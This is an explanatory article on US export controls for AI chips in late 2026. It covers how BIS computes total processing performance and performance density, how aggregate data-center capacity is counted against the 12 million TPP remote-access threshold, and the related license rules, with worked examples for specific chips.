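# Compute thresholds in US export controls and how the compute an end use needs is estimated

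## What US export controls count, and who does the counting

Export controls are laws that limit which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, who may receive them, and what the recipient may do with them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on most civilian goods that also have military uses. Since October 2022, BIS has applied them to the chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence. It decides which chips need permission by measuring their computing power, or "compute", and a compute threshold is the number at which permission becomes necessary. A harder question is how much compute a given piece of work takes, and how anyone outside the company doing the work could know.

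### Licenses and the questions behind them

The International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls*, a Commerce Department guide for exporters, defines an export license as a government document that authorizes a specific export transaction. Most exporters never need one. About 95 percent of exported items ship without a license, according to the agency's *U.S. Export Licenses*. The exporter has to determine whether a sale needs one and look into the buyer's intended use before shipping.

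BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732* is the chapter that takes an exporter through them step by step. It starts from plain questions. What is the item? Where is it going? Who will receive it? What will they do with it? (One more concerns the parties' other conduct, such as financing a weapons project.)

Some controls depend on the item and its destination together. The exporter finds the item's entry on the Commerce Control List, alone or by asking BIS; advanced AI chips are in entry 3A090. For most entries, a chart then shows which countries the item needs a license for. Controls on the end user and end use depend instead on the buyer and the purpose, and they can apply to goods that are not on the list. License exceptions, which are standing permissions for defined cases, lift many of the item and destination controls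 but generally not the end-user and end-use controls.

Whether a seller needs a US license to ship a few thousand of Nvidia's top AI chips to a data center in Frankfurt depends on who owns the data center and who uses it. If a German firm owns it and serves German carmakers, the seller needs no license. If its parent company is in Shenzhen, the seller needs a license because of who the buyer is. If it is German-owned but rents its machines to a Shenzhen company, the seller has needed a license since November 19, 2026 when the rented capacity exceeds 12 million units of the rules' speed measure, because of what the buyer will do with the chips. If the Shenzhen customer turns up only after delivery, the data center itself must apply for the license under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule that created the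 control on rented capacity.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) groups countries by the kind of risk it sees in them. The most important group here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The State Department decides which countries those are, and its list prevails if BIS's copy differs, according to a note in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*. The group has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The chip rules add Macau and treat Hong Kong as part of China, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

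The restrictions apply to a company if its headquarters, or that of its ultimate parent, is in one of these places (a "restricted-country company"). The location of the office that places the order does not decide this, so a Beijing firm's Singapore subsidiary is a restricted-country company, while a Texan firm's is not. BIS added the headquarters test to the chip rules in October 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), citing press and other open reporting that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers outside China.

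The outcome of a license application depends a good deal on the starting point the rules prescribe. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless it finds a reason not to, while under a presumption of denial the applicant has to persuade BIS to grant it. According to A&O Shearman, BIS currently presumes denial for most advanced chips bound for Macau, D:5 countries or their companies, and presumes approval for countries listed only in the groups for general national security or missile concerns. The firm says BIS decides case by case on certain less powerful chips for China and on applications that involve data centers serving restricted-country companies. A good account of what the customer needs the compute for can affect the decision most in these case-by-case classes.

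### What the chips do

An AI chip multiplies and adds thousands of pairs of decimal numbers at once, far more than an ordinary computer processor does. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and the number a chip can do each second is its speed in FLOP/s.

The arithmetic is used to train or run a model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Training finds good values for them. To train a language model, the computer feeds it text, has it predict each next fragment, measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. During inference, when someone uses the finished model, the weights stay fixed and the chips use them to compute an answer to the user's question, one fragment at a time.

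Training a large AI model and running it, which is called inference, both take many chips. A model with a trillion weights that each take up one byte of memory needs a trillion bytes for the weights alone, and an Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, holds 80 billion. At least 13 H100s must therefore share the model and pass partial results to one another over fast connections to answer even one question. Training also requires so much arithmetic that it would take one chip thousands of years. With inference, a single answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a popular service answers millions of people every day, and software agents that work for hours on a task use far more computation than a short chat does.

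A regulator has to ask how the chips will be used, largely because the same chips do both jobs and a shipping document does not show which one the buyer intends.

### Speed, capacity and total

US rules have counted compute in three places: in the chip, in the data center and in the finished model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Buyers can get around a limit on single chips by linking many slower ones. After its first chip rule in October 2022, BIS also learned that some chips below the limit came close to the restricted ones for training models. In response, it added a limit in 2023 on performance density, which relates a chip's TPP to its size. BIS said this would stop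 buyers from ordering a larger number of small data center chips that together match the restricted ones.

For a data center, the relevant figure is aggregate TPP, the total across its chips. Interest in this figure grew because companies no longer needed to own chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the best chips in the mid-2020s but apparently could rent time on them, which is called remote access, and that imports of AI chips into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose sharply. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The new remote access rule counts the capacity that a data center provides to restricted-country companies, in one building or across linked sites. WilmerHale's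 *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the earlier advice against the rule.

Whether BIS had the power to do this is debatable. The agency says its 2023 wording already covered rented compute, a claim that National Law Review treats as a trick. WilmerHale notes that BIS had pressed Congress for a law giving it authority over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that authority.

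For a model, the controls count the total operations used to train it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations (Faegre Drinker, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*). BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule permanently removed the weight control (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

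TPP, whether of a chip or a data center, expresses a rate. The 10^26 figure is a total. The two relate as speed relates to distance:

total operations = operations per second × number of seconds

An H100 working on 16-bit numbers does at most about 10^15 operations per second, or 8.6 × 10^19 per day. At that rate, one chip would need about 1.16 million days, or 3,200 years, to do 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips would need 116 days, and a thousand would need a little over three years. Real workloads never keep every chip at its peak, so the true times are longer, but ten times as many chips still take about a tenth as long.

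Because a capacity threshold limits a rate, a developer can stay under it and still reach a large total of operations by taking longer, though the model then arrives late in a fast-moving field. If the limit is on the total instead, an official cannot tell from it how many chips are in the building today. The quantities also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. A chip's speed is on the maker's data sheet before the sale. Capacity rented to a customer appears in the data center's inventory and contracts, which the operator holds. The number of operations in a training run appears only in the records of whoever ran it.

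### Why BIS controls the chips, and why it now writes "SI"

The November 2026 rule repeatedly uses the terms "advanced SI semiconductors" and "advanced SI models", where SI stands for Super Intelligence. Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order's full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same meaning that federal law gave the old one, so it does not imply a machine cleverer than people. An "AI model" in a 2023 rule is therefore the same kind of thing as an "SI model" in a 2026 rule, and agencies need not rewrite earlier regulations. This holds at least until Congress adopts a new definition, which the order told the President's science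 adviser to propose within 60 days.

The stated purpose of the controls has changed less than their terminology. In the remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the danger as models that support military and intelligence work, such as the development of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, the theft of algorithms, and weaponized disinformation. The 2023 rule gave more detail on battlefield uses, listing faster and more accurate military decisions, better planning and logistics, unmanned combat systems, target recognition, and guidance for hypersonic missiles.

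One commenter on the 2022 rule objected that China's military systems mostly run on older, domestically made chips that US controls barely affect. BIS conceded that this may be true of some weapons, but replied that the most advanced ones, and the supercomputers that help design them, depend on advanced chips. That reply is better supported for supercomputers, which have long been used in weapons design, than for large AI models, for which BIS was mostly anticipating future uses in 2023.

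The controls apply to whole countries and their companies, although the concern is military use. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" ties civilian technology firms to military development, and BIS says this makes it much harder to identify transactions that will stay civilian. If the agency cannot sort customers by intent, it has to rely on where they are headquartered and how much compute is involved. The one exception based on use lets data centers provide compute to restricted-country companies without the new license for commercial recommender systems, which rank products in an online shop or posts on a social network. BIS judges that these systems do not pose the same threat.

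All of these reasons concern what a model can do, but the thresholds are based on how much arithmetic a chip or data center can perform. BIS treats computing capacity as a sign of what a model can do, so how well the controls work depends on how good a sign it is.

### The applicant, the official and the rule-writer

Three people have to put a number on compute, and they know different things.

The applicant, an exporter or data center operator seeking permission, is closest to the facts and has the strongest interest in how they look. From October 2024 to November 2026, data centers abroad could seek advance approval through the Data Center Validated End User program, which required a technology control plan describing how much compute each end use needed. Although the program has ended, an operator who serves companies from restricted countries still has to know how much capacity each one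 gets, and an applicant in a case-by-case review still has to make the request look reasonable.

Licensing officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decide whether to believe what applicants send them, usually in a hurry. BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, approved 85 percent of them and took 38 days on average, according to figures in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). Industry data in the same article put the wait at 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licenses covering older-generation chips and exports of leading-edge circuits to allies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted 585 funded positions at BIS in fiscal 2024, up from 403 in 2013, and found that the agency had no long-term plan for its workforce. Those positions cover enforcement as well as licensing.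 BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 puts civil and criminal penalties in calendar 2025 at about $324 million. An applicant who understates a figure risks a penalty if someone notices.

The rule-writer sets the threshold that determines which cases reach the official, without seeing individual applications and for chips and models that may not exist yet. The rule-writer does not always work at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, wording that WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Because the rule is an interim final rule, it took effect on publication, with comments open for the following 60 days. Companies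 must therefore already follow its figures but can contest them until mid-January 2027.

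## Calculating the processing performance of a chip and a data center

Every compute figure in the chip rules starts from the speed of a single chip, and BIS prescribes how to work that speed out. The formula is in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, which the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote in October 2023:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. In each operation the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is roughly what happens each time a model applies one of its weights. Chip makers count this as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS normally equals the FLOP/s figure on the data sheet. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip contains several processing units, their TPPs add up.

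Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, so a chip can usually handle about twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones. Multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels this difference. In the agency's example, a chip that does 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits both have a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts.

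### Four chips worked through

Nvidia lists the 16-bit speed of its fastest H100 as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. A footnote to the data sheet adds that this figure assumes "sparsity" and that the speed is half as high without it. The correct starting point is therefore 989.5 trillion FLOP/s, and

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

At 8 bits, the listed speed is 3,958 trillion operations per second. Half of that is 1,979 trillion, which multiplied by 8 again gives a TPP of 15,832. For the 64-bit numbers that scientists use in simulations, Nvidia advertises 60 trillion FLOP/s, which gives a TPP of 3,840. This much lower result has no effect because only the highest TPP counts.

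Sparsity is a shortcut for calculations that contain many zeros. A chip can skip multiplications by zero if the zeros fall in a suitable pattern, and the maker then advertises the speed as if the chip had done them. BIS does not count the skipped steps. For a chip that can process both sparse and dense data, TPP is based on its speed on dense data.

An applicant who overlooks the data sheet's sparsity footnote calculates a TPP of 31,664 for an H100, exactly twice the correct figure. An applicant who accounts for sparsity but multiplies the data sheet's FLOP/s by the 2 in the TPP formula gets the same wrong result, because the FLOP/s figure already includes that 2. The opposite mistake is to halve a speed that was already dense, which gives half the correct TPP. A licensing official who recalculates an applicant's TPP and finds it off by a factor of two should check for these errors before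 suspecting anything more serious.

The chip name on an invoice may not be enough to determine TPP, because Nvidia sells the H100 in versions with different speeds. The plug-in card has a listed 16-bit speed of 1,513 trillion FLOP/s, which assumes sparsity. Halving that to remove the sparsity gain gives 756.5, and multiplying by 16 bits gives a TPP of 12,104, about a quarter less than the faster version.

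The H200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, has the same arithmetic speed and so the same TPP. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s or H200s. AMD rates its MI325X at about 1,307 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, without sparsity, for a TPP of 20,912. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, does about 148 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chips within 12 million TPP |
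|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000 | 5,067 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 80 | 3,350 | 757 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 141 | 4,800 | 757 |
| MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 256 | 6,000 | 573 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, provides a check on two of these results. It names the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips with a TPP below 21,000. The MI325X is below that threshold by less than half a percent. With the sparsity error, the H200 would appear to be far above it.

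All of these are peak speeds. BIS uses the highest value the manufacturer claims in its literature, so a seller cannot argue for a lower TPP by showing that real programs run slower.

### Performance density

The agency's formula for performance density, its safeguard against bulk orders of small chips, is:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and its area is in square millimeters. Dies count only if they do the calculating (logic dies) and have "non-planar" transistors, a three-dimensional design that manufacturers use at about 16 nanometers and below. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, a Commerce Department official clarified in November 2023 that the whole area of such a die counts, including the parts that hold data, but separate stacks of memory beside it do not.

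The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. The H20 uses the same die with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. The formula still counts the whole die area, so the H20's density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. The H20 falls just under two cut-offs in the 2023 text, 2,400 for TPP and 3.2 for density. A smaller chip can exceed the density cut-off even with a lower TPP. For example, a chip with a TPP of 1,600, about a third lower than the H20's, and a die of 200 square millimeters would have a density of 8.

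Splitting a fast chip into smaller ones on the same board does not avoid the thresholds. CSET explains that TPP and performance density apply at the highest level of integration, up to and including the circuit board, so two chips with a TPP of 3,000 each on one board count as 6,000. A die can also have a different TPP from the product it ends up in, because manufacturers often reduce its performance during testing and packaging.

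### Adding up a data center

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of each chip. Under the regulations as of August 2026, reproduced by CustomsMobile, license applicants had to enter the total for all chips in a shipment on the form, preferably with an accompanying letter explaining the calculation.

Dividing the remote access rule's threshold of 12 million by the TPP of an H100 converts it into H100-equivalents:

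12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data center with 757 H100s has a total TPP of 11,984,824, and one more chip takes it past the 12 million threshold. Many data centers install these chips in servers of eight, so they can fit at most 94 full servers (752 chips) under the threshold. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* rounds the H100 limit to 750 and gives a limit of about 330 for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, which implies a TPP of roughly 36,000 per B200.

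Dividing aggregate TPP by the bit length gives the speed in trillions of FLOP/s. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion FLOP/s, or 7.5 × 10^17. At 8 bits, the same machines do 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A FLOP/s figure therefore means little without its bit length, and an official comparing two applications has to make sure both use the same one.

Most data centers own a mixture of chips. Suppose a customer rents 300 H100s, 200 MI325Xs and 100 B200s:

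- 300 × 15,832 = 4,749,600
- 200 × 20,912 = 4,182,400
- 100 × 36,000 = 3,600,000

The total is 12,532,000, or about 792 H100-equivalents, so the customer is over the threshold with only 600 chips. An operator that compares the chip count with "about 750" would miss this, and the gap between the chip count and the number of H100-equivalents will widen as faster chips replace the H100.

The sum also runs across linked data centers, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites that each provide such companies with 7 million TPP are both below the threshold if they run separately, but their total is 14 million if they are linked. The law firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether their facilities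 count as linked and whether to separate the machines that serve restricted-country companies from the rest. It also identifies the way this sum is calculated as a subject for public comment.

### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate once it has the data. It does not measure how much data the chip can hold, how quickly data reaches the arithmetic units (memory bandwidth), or how quickly chips exchange results (interconnect bandwidth). For some work, these matter more than calculation speed.

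A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each fits in the memory of either an H20 or an H100. The model writes text one fragment, called a token, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all 70 billion bytes from memory and do about 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight.

| Time for one token, one user | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 17.5 milliseconds | 20.9 milliseconds |
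| Doing the arithmetic at 8 bits | 0.47 milliseconds | 0.07 milliseconds |

Both chips spend nearly all their time waiting for data from memory. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP, yet it can generate at most about 57 tokens per second, compared with 48 for the H100, because its memory is about a fifth faster. Neither chip reaches its limit in practice.

The comparison changes when an operator serves many people at once. The chip can read the weights once and use them for every user's next token, so the reading time stays the same while the arithmetic grows with each user. On these figures, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading at about 37 users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. But the chip must also store and reread a record of each user's conversation. With this model loaded, the H20 has 26 billion bytes left for those records and the H100 only 10 billion, so the H100 may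 run out of memory long before it can use its extra speed. An operator would normally respond by spreading the model over several H100s, which then need fast links between them.

The H20 is much weaker at reading a long prompt, because a chip can process all the words of a prompt together, which makes arithmetic the bottleneck. A prompt of 10,000 tokens requires about 1.4 × 10^15 operations on this model, which takes at least 4.7 seconds on an H20 and 0.7 on an H100. Training also relies heavily on arithmetic, and matching one H100's peak would take nearly seven H20s. An official who goes by TPP alone will therefore estimate the H20's training performance about right but badly underrate its performance at writing long answers.

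Interconnect bandwidth matters most when many chips share one model. Nvidia's data sheet lists 900 billion bytes per second for NVLink, its dedicated connection between chips, and 128 billion for the ordinary connection inside a server. A group of 750 H100s has the same aggregate TPP whether NVLink or only the slower connection joins the chips in each server, but it can train a large model far more efficiently with NVLink.

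### The H20 and the license requirement of April 2025

BIS's first chip rule, in October 2022, combined processing performance with a limit on interconnect speed, and Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed below that limit. In 2023, as CSET recounts, BIS dropped the interconnect measure and relied on TPP, performance density and whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centers. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has very little arithmetic capacity for its size, but its interconnect is as fast as the H100's, at 900 billion bytes per second, and its memory is faster.

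According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, the chip controls concentrated on processors until December 2024, when BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor in most AI chips. The rule targeted memory as a component, and Nvidia continued to sell the H20, a finished processor with the stacks already inside.

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to send the H20 to China or other D:5 countries. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing a few days later and warned of charges of up to about $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. The requirement also covered any other chip that reached the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. It did not use TPP, and the H20's TPP was modest.

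Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer and did not mention inference. That reason is plausible, since supercomputers also depend on moving data quickly between processors. But the H20's memory made it valuable for inference too, and the license requirement applied to both uses. Nvidia said in July 2025 that the government had assured it that licenses would be granted, so the episode is better evidence that TPP had missed something important than that the government had decided how to respond.

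In January 2026, BIS added a memory bandwidth limit to the regulations. A sale to China can get case-by-case review only if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 billion bytes per second. DRAM is the ordinary type of computer memory and includes high-bandwidth memory. The H200, at 4,800, and the MI325X, at 6,000, are under the bandwidth limit. A chip with a TPP as low as the H20's would still be ineligible if its memory bandwidth were 8,000 billion bytes per second.

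The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of DRAM bandwidth counts all traffic between the processor and its DRAM, whether the memory shares a package with the processor or sits elsewhere on the board, so that a designer cannot lower the total by moving memory. It excludes only memory that the chip reaches over an external link, and only if that traffic already counts toward interconnect bandwidth. Applicants must also report the interconnect bandwidth, the amount of memory in the package and the chip's peak power use. An independent American laboratory must confirm the performance figures before the chips ship.

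However, BIS did not limit interconnect bandwidth or memory size in that rule, so a chip with very fast links or a very large memory can still qualify. Another condition does more to exclude a chip like the H20. The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of that product shipped to US customers, and a chip made for the Chinese market has few or no US sales.

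The 12 million threshold for rented capacity is still measured only in TPP. A company from a restricted country can rent either 757 H100s or 757 H200s before a data center reaches the threshold, but the H200s provide 43 percent more memory bandwidth and 76 percent more memory.

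## Finding the compute thresholds in force in December 2026

In early December 2026, five compute thresholds apply to exports of AI chips. Two apply to a single chip, one to a supercomputer, and two to the capacity a data center rents out. The table lists them in the order an exporter would check them. An operator whose chips are already installed can start with the last two rows.

| Question | Number | Consequence |
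|---|---|---|
| Is the chip on the control list? | TPP of 4,800, or less for dense chips | The seller needs a license for many destinations and buyers |
| Can a sale to China get case-by-case review? | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | BIS weighs the application instead of presuming denial |
| Will the chip go into a supercomputer in Macau or a D:5 country? | 100 petaFLOP/s at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits | The seller needs a license, even for many weaker chips |
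| Is a restricted-country company the data center's main remote user? | More than 50 percent of its compute | On BIS's reading, the seller has needed a license since 2023 |
| How much capacity do restricted-country companies rent there in total? | More than 12 million aggregate TPP | The seller or the operator needs a license |

### Whether the chip is on the list

Entry 3A090 sorts AI processors into two bands. The thresholds come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The November 2026 rule did not change them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A chip belongs to a band if it meets the thresholds in either of that band's two rows.

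| Band | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H100 is far inside the upper band, 3A090.a, while the H20 narrowly misses the lower band on both rows. A small chip with a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 8 is slower than the H20 but still falls in the upper band.

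The 2023 rule created a license exception that lets sellers send lower-band data center chips to China after notifying BIS, which can still require a license. For chips that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centers, only the 4,800 TPP threshold applies. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,300, so it is on the list.

A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory sold as a component. Computers that contain listed chips fall under a separate entry, 4A090, and some other entries have a ".z" paragraph for products, such as encryption equipment, that contain one. A seller of whole servers therefore starts from the same chip thresholds as a seller of bare chips.

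### Where the chip is going

A seller needs a license to ship a listed chip to a country in group D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile concerns) or D:5, unless the country is also in one of the friendlier groups, A:5 and A:6. The seller also needs a license if the buyer is a company from a restricted country, wherever the buyer's office is.

Since November 19, the same license requirement has applied to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will pass the chips on. The requirement depends on the item and the destination and has no minimum quantity, so a supplier needs a license to send even one H100 server to a Malaysian university. According to Greenberg Traurig, BIS decides case by case and considers how well the country's export controls work and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. Buyers with American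 headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the seller files monthly reports listing the parties, the TPP and quantity of each product, and the shipping dates. The Commerce Secretary can add countries.

The United Arab Emirates has its own arrangement. Holland & Knight describes it as a license requirement with an exception for deals that involve only pre-approved entities, and Greenberg Traurig traces the favorable treatment to an earlier rule. An exporter to Abu Dhabi has to find out whether every party to the deal is pre-approved.

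### Chips that BIS may approve for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews most applications to ship listed chips to China with a presumption of denial. The exception is chips below its TPP and memory bandwidth limits, such as the H200, which it began reviewing case by case in January 2026. It expected this change to add about 100 applications a year.

A chip that meets the performance limits must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The exporter must certify that the shipment will not delay any American customer's order, including orders for the exporter's other advanced chips, and will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The Chinese buyer must have physical security and customer screening good enough to keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also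 name the remote users who are in, or whose ultimate parent is in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The American laboratory that checks the chips may test a sample that it picks itself, and it must have no financial stake in any party to the deal.

The volume cap is half of the product's US shipments, so it rises with US sales. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, up to 500,000 can go to China and Macau under this policy. Those chips would total 7.9 billion TPP, about 660 times the threshold for rented capacity. BIS can still refuse any individual application.

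The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments of the same chips from a third country to China, and for sales to a Chinese company's data center outside China. On paper, then, a Shenzhen company is more likely to get a license for H200s in its Shenzhen data center than in one it owns in Malaysia. If it rents H200s in Malaysia from another company, neither policy applies, and the thresholds for rented capacity apply instead.

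### Supercomputers in restricted countries

BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 petaFLOP/s on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second, and the volume is that of a 6,400-square-foot floor with racks six and a half feet high. A seller needs a license if it knows that a chip or computer on the control list will go into such a machine in Macau or a D:5 country. This requirement also covers many chips that are too slow for 3A090.

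Nvidia advertises 60 trillion 64-bit operations per second for the H100, so 1,667 H100s reach the 64-bit limit. They fit into about 209 servers, which take up a small part of the permitted volume. An exporter cannot calculate this from TPP, which usually reflects a chip's speed on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Chip designers can leave out most of the 64-bit circuitry without hurting AI work, so a large group of such chips can have a high aggregate TPP but stay below the 64-bit limit. In that case, the exporter also has to check the 32-bit figure.

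### Data centers that mainly serve a restricted-country company

Since October 2023, a seller has needed a license to ship listed chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, BIS wrote that this phrase had always covered more than buying or owning the chips, including cases in which such a company remotely uses more than half of a data center's compute. Many companies had taken the phrase to mean only the buyer or owner. Holland & Knight notes that BIS advises companies that broke the requirement under its reading to report themselves.

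Because this test uses a share, it can catch very small sites. If a Chinese company rents 60 of a data center's 100 H100s, it is renting under a million TPP, but by BIS's reading the seller still needed a license. A data center with 10,000 H100s that rents 3,000 to the same company easily passes the 50 percent test, but its total of 47.5 million TPP is about four times the newer limit, so an operator has to check both limits.

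### The 12 million limit on rented capacity

The newer limit is in § 744.24 of the regulations, the core of the remote access rule. An exporter needs a license if it knows that listed chips or servers are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP "to or for" restricted-country companies. In export law, knowing includes being aware of a high probability. The limit applies to the combined total for all such customers at the site, so four companies that rent 200 H100s each exceed it.

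A small amount of current hardware exceeds the 12 million TPP threshold. National Law Review estimates that five of Nvidia's 72-chip B200 racks, or four racks of the newer B300, are enough. With H100s it takes 95 servers, which together draw about one megawatt. By comparison, BIS's May 2025 guidance directed exporters' attention to data centers above 10 megawatts.

**Who counts as a customer.** The words "to or for" extend the control beyond companies that log in themselves. Holland & Knight quote BIS as including a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a D:5 company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reads the rule the same way. The last case could be very broad. If a French developer rents 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt and licenses the finished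 model to a Beijing bank, it has provided a model to a Chinese company, even though the bank never used the chips. The Frankfurt operator then has to decide whether to count all 1,000 chips or only those used for the bank's model, and the license requirement depends on the answer.

Law firms also differ on which companies are covered. Most say the test is the location of a company's headquarters or ultimate parent. Jones Day also includes companies that individuals or entities in China own or control, and Holland & Knight thinks BIS's note on customer checks supports this broader reading. A Singapore startup with a Chinese majority investor but no Chinese parent company could be covered under the broader reading but not the narrower one.

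**Linked data centers.** BIS adds up the capacity of linked sites, even if the links are only digital. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting capacity among sites. The definition probably affects large cloud companies most, because they design their sites to share work, and a small operator with two separate halls and separate customers least.

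**Changes after delivery.** If a data center starts to serve restricted-country companies above the limit after its chips arrive, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs a license even though the hardware has not moved. Whoever makes the change, such as the owner or operator, must apply, even if they took no part in the original import. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) concludes that the rule can therefore cover chips already installed. A seller who ships without a license must now warn the recipient about this rule, a duty that Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) places in § 744.24(e).

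No license exception applies, and WilmerHale finds no exemption for overseas data centers run by American companies. Foreign-made servers are also covered if they contain listed American chips, because the usual allowance for foreign goods with a small share of American content does not apply. However, chips in a data center in the United States have never been exported, and National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover them. For example, it would not stop a Chinese company from renting 10,000 H100s in Virginia.

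The exclusion for commercial recommender systems covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and the arrangement must be reported to BIS. A system that also generates text, images, video or software does not qualify, even if recommending is its main purpose. This may become a problem for online shops and social networks as they build generative models into the same products.

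**Review and deadlines.** BIS reviews applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. Operators that already served restricted-country companies above the limit must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, or "face future export restrictions". A pending application does not meet the deadline. If a license takes 76 days, as industry data showed for some chip licenses in 2025, an operator had to apply by December 3 to get one in time. Shipments already on their way on November 19 can still be delivered under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days.

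The 60-day comment period ends on January 18, 2027, a federal holiday, and Morrison Foerster gives January 19 as the last day. BIS appears to have issued no FAQs or corrections by early December, so operators are relying on the text and law firms' readings of it.

### How much compute Chinese companies rent abroad

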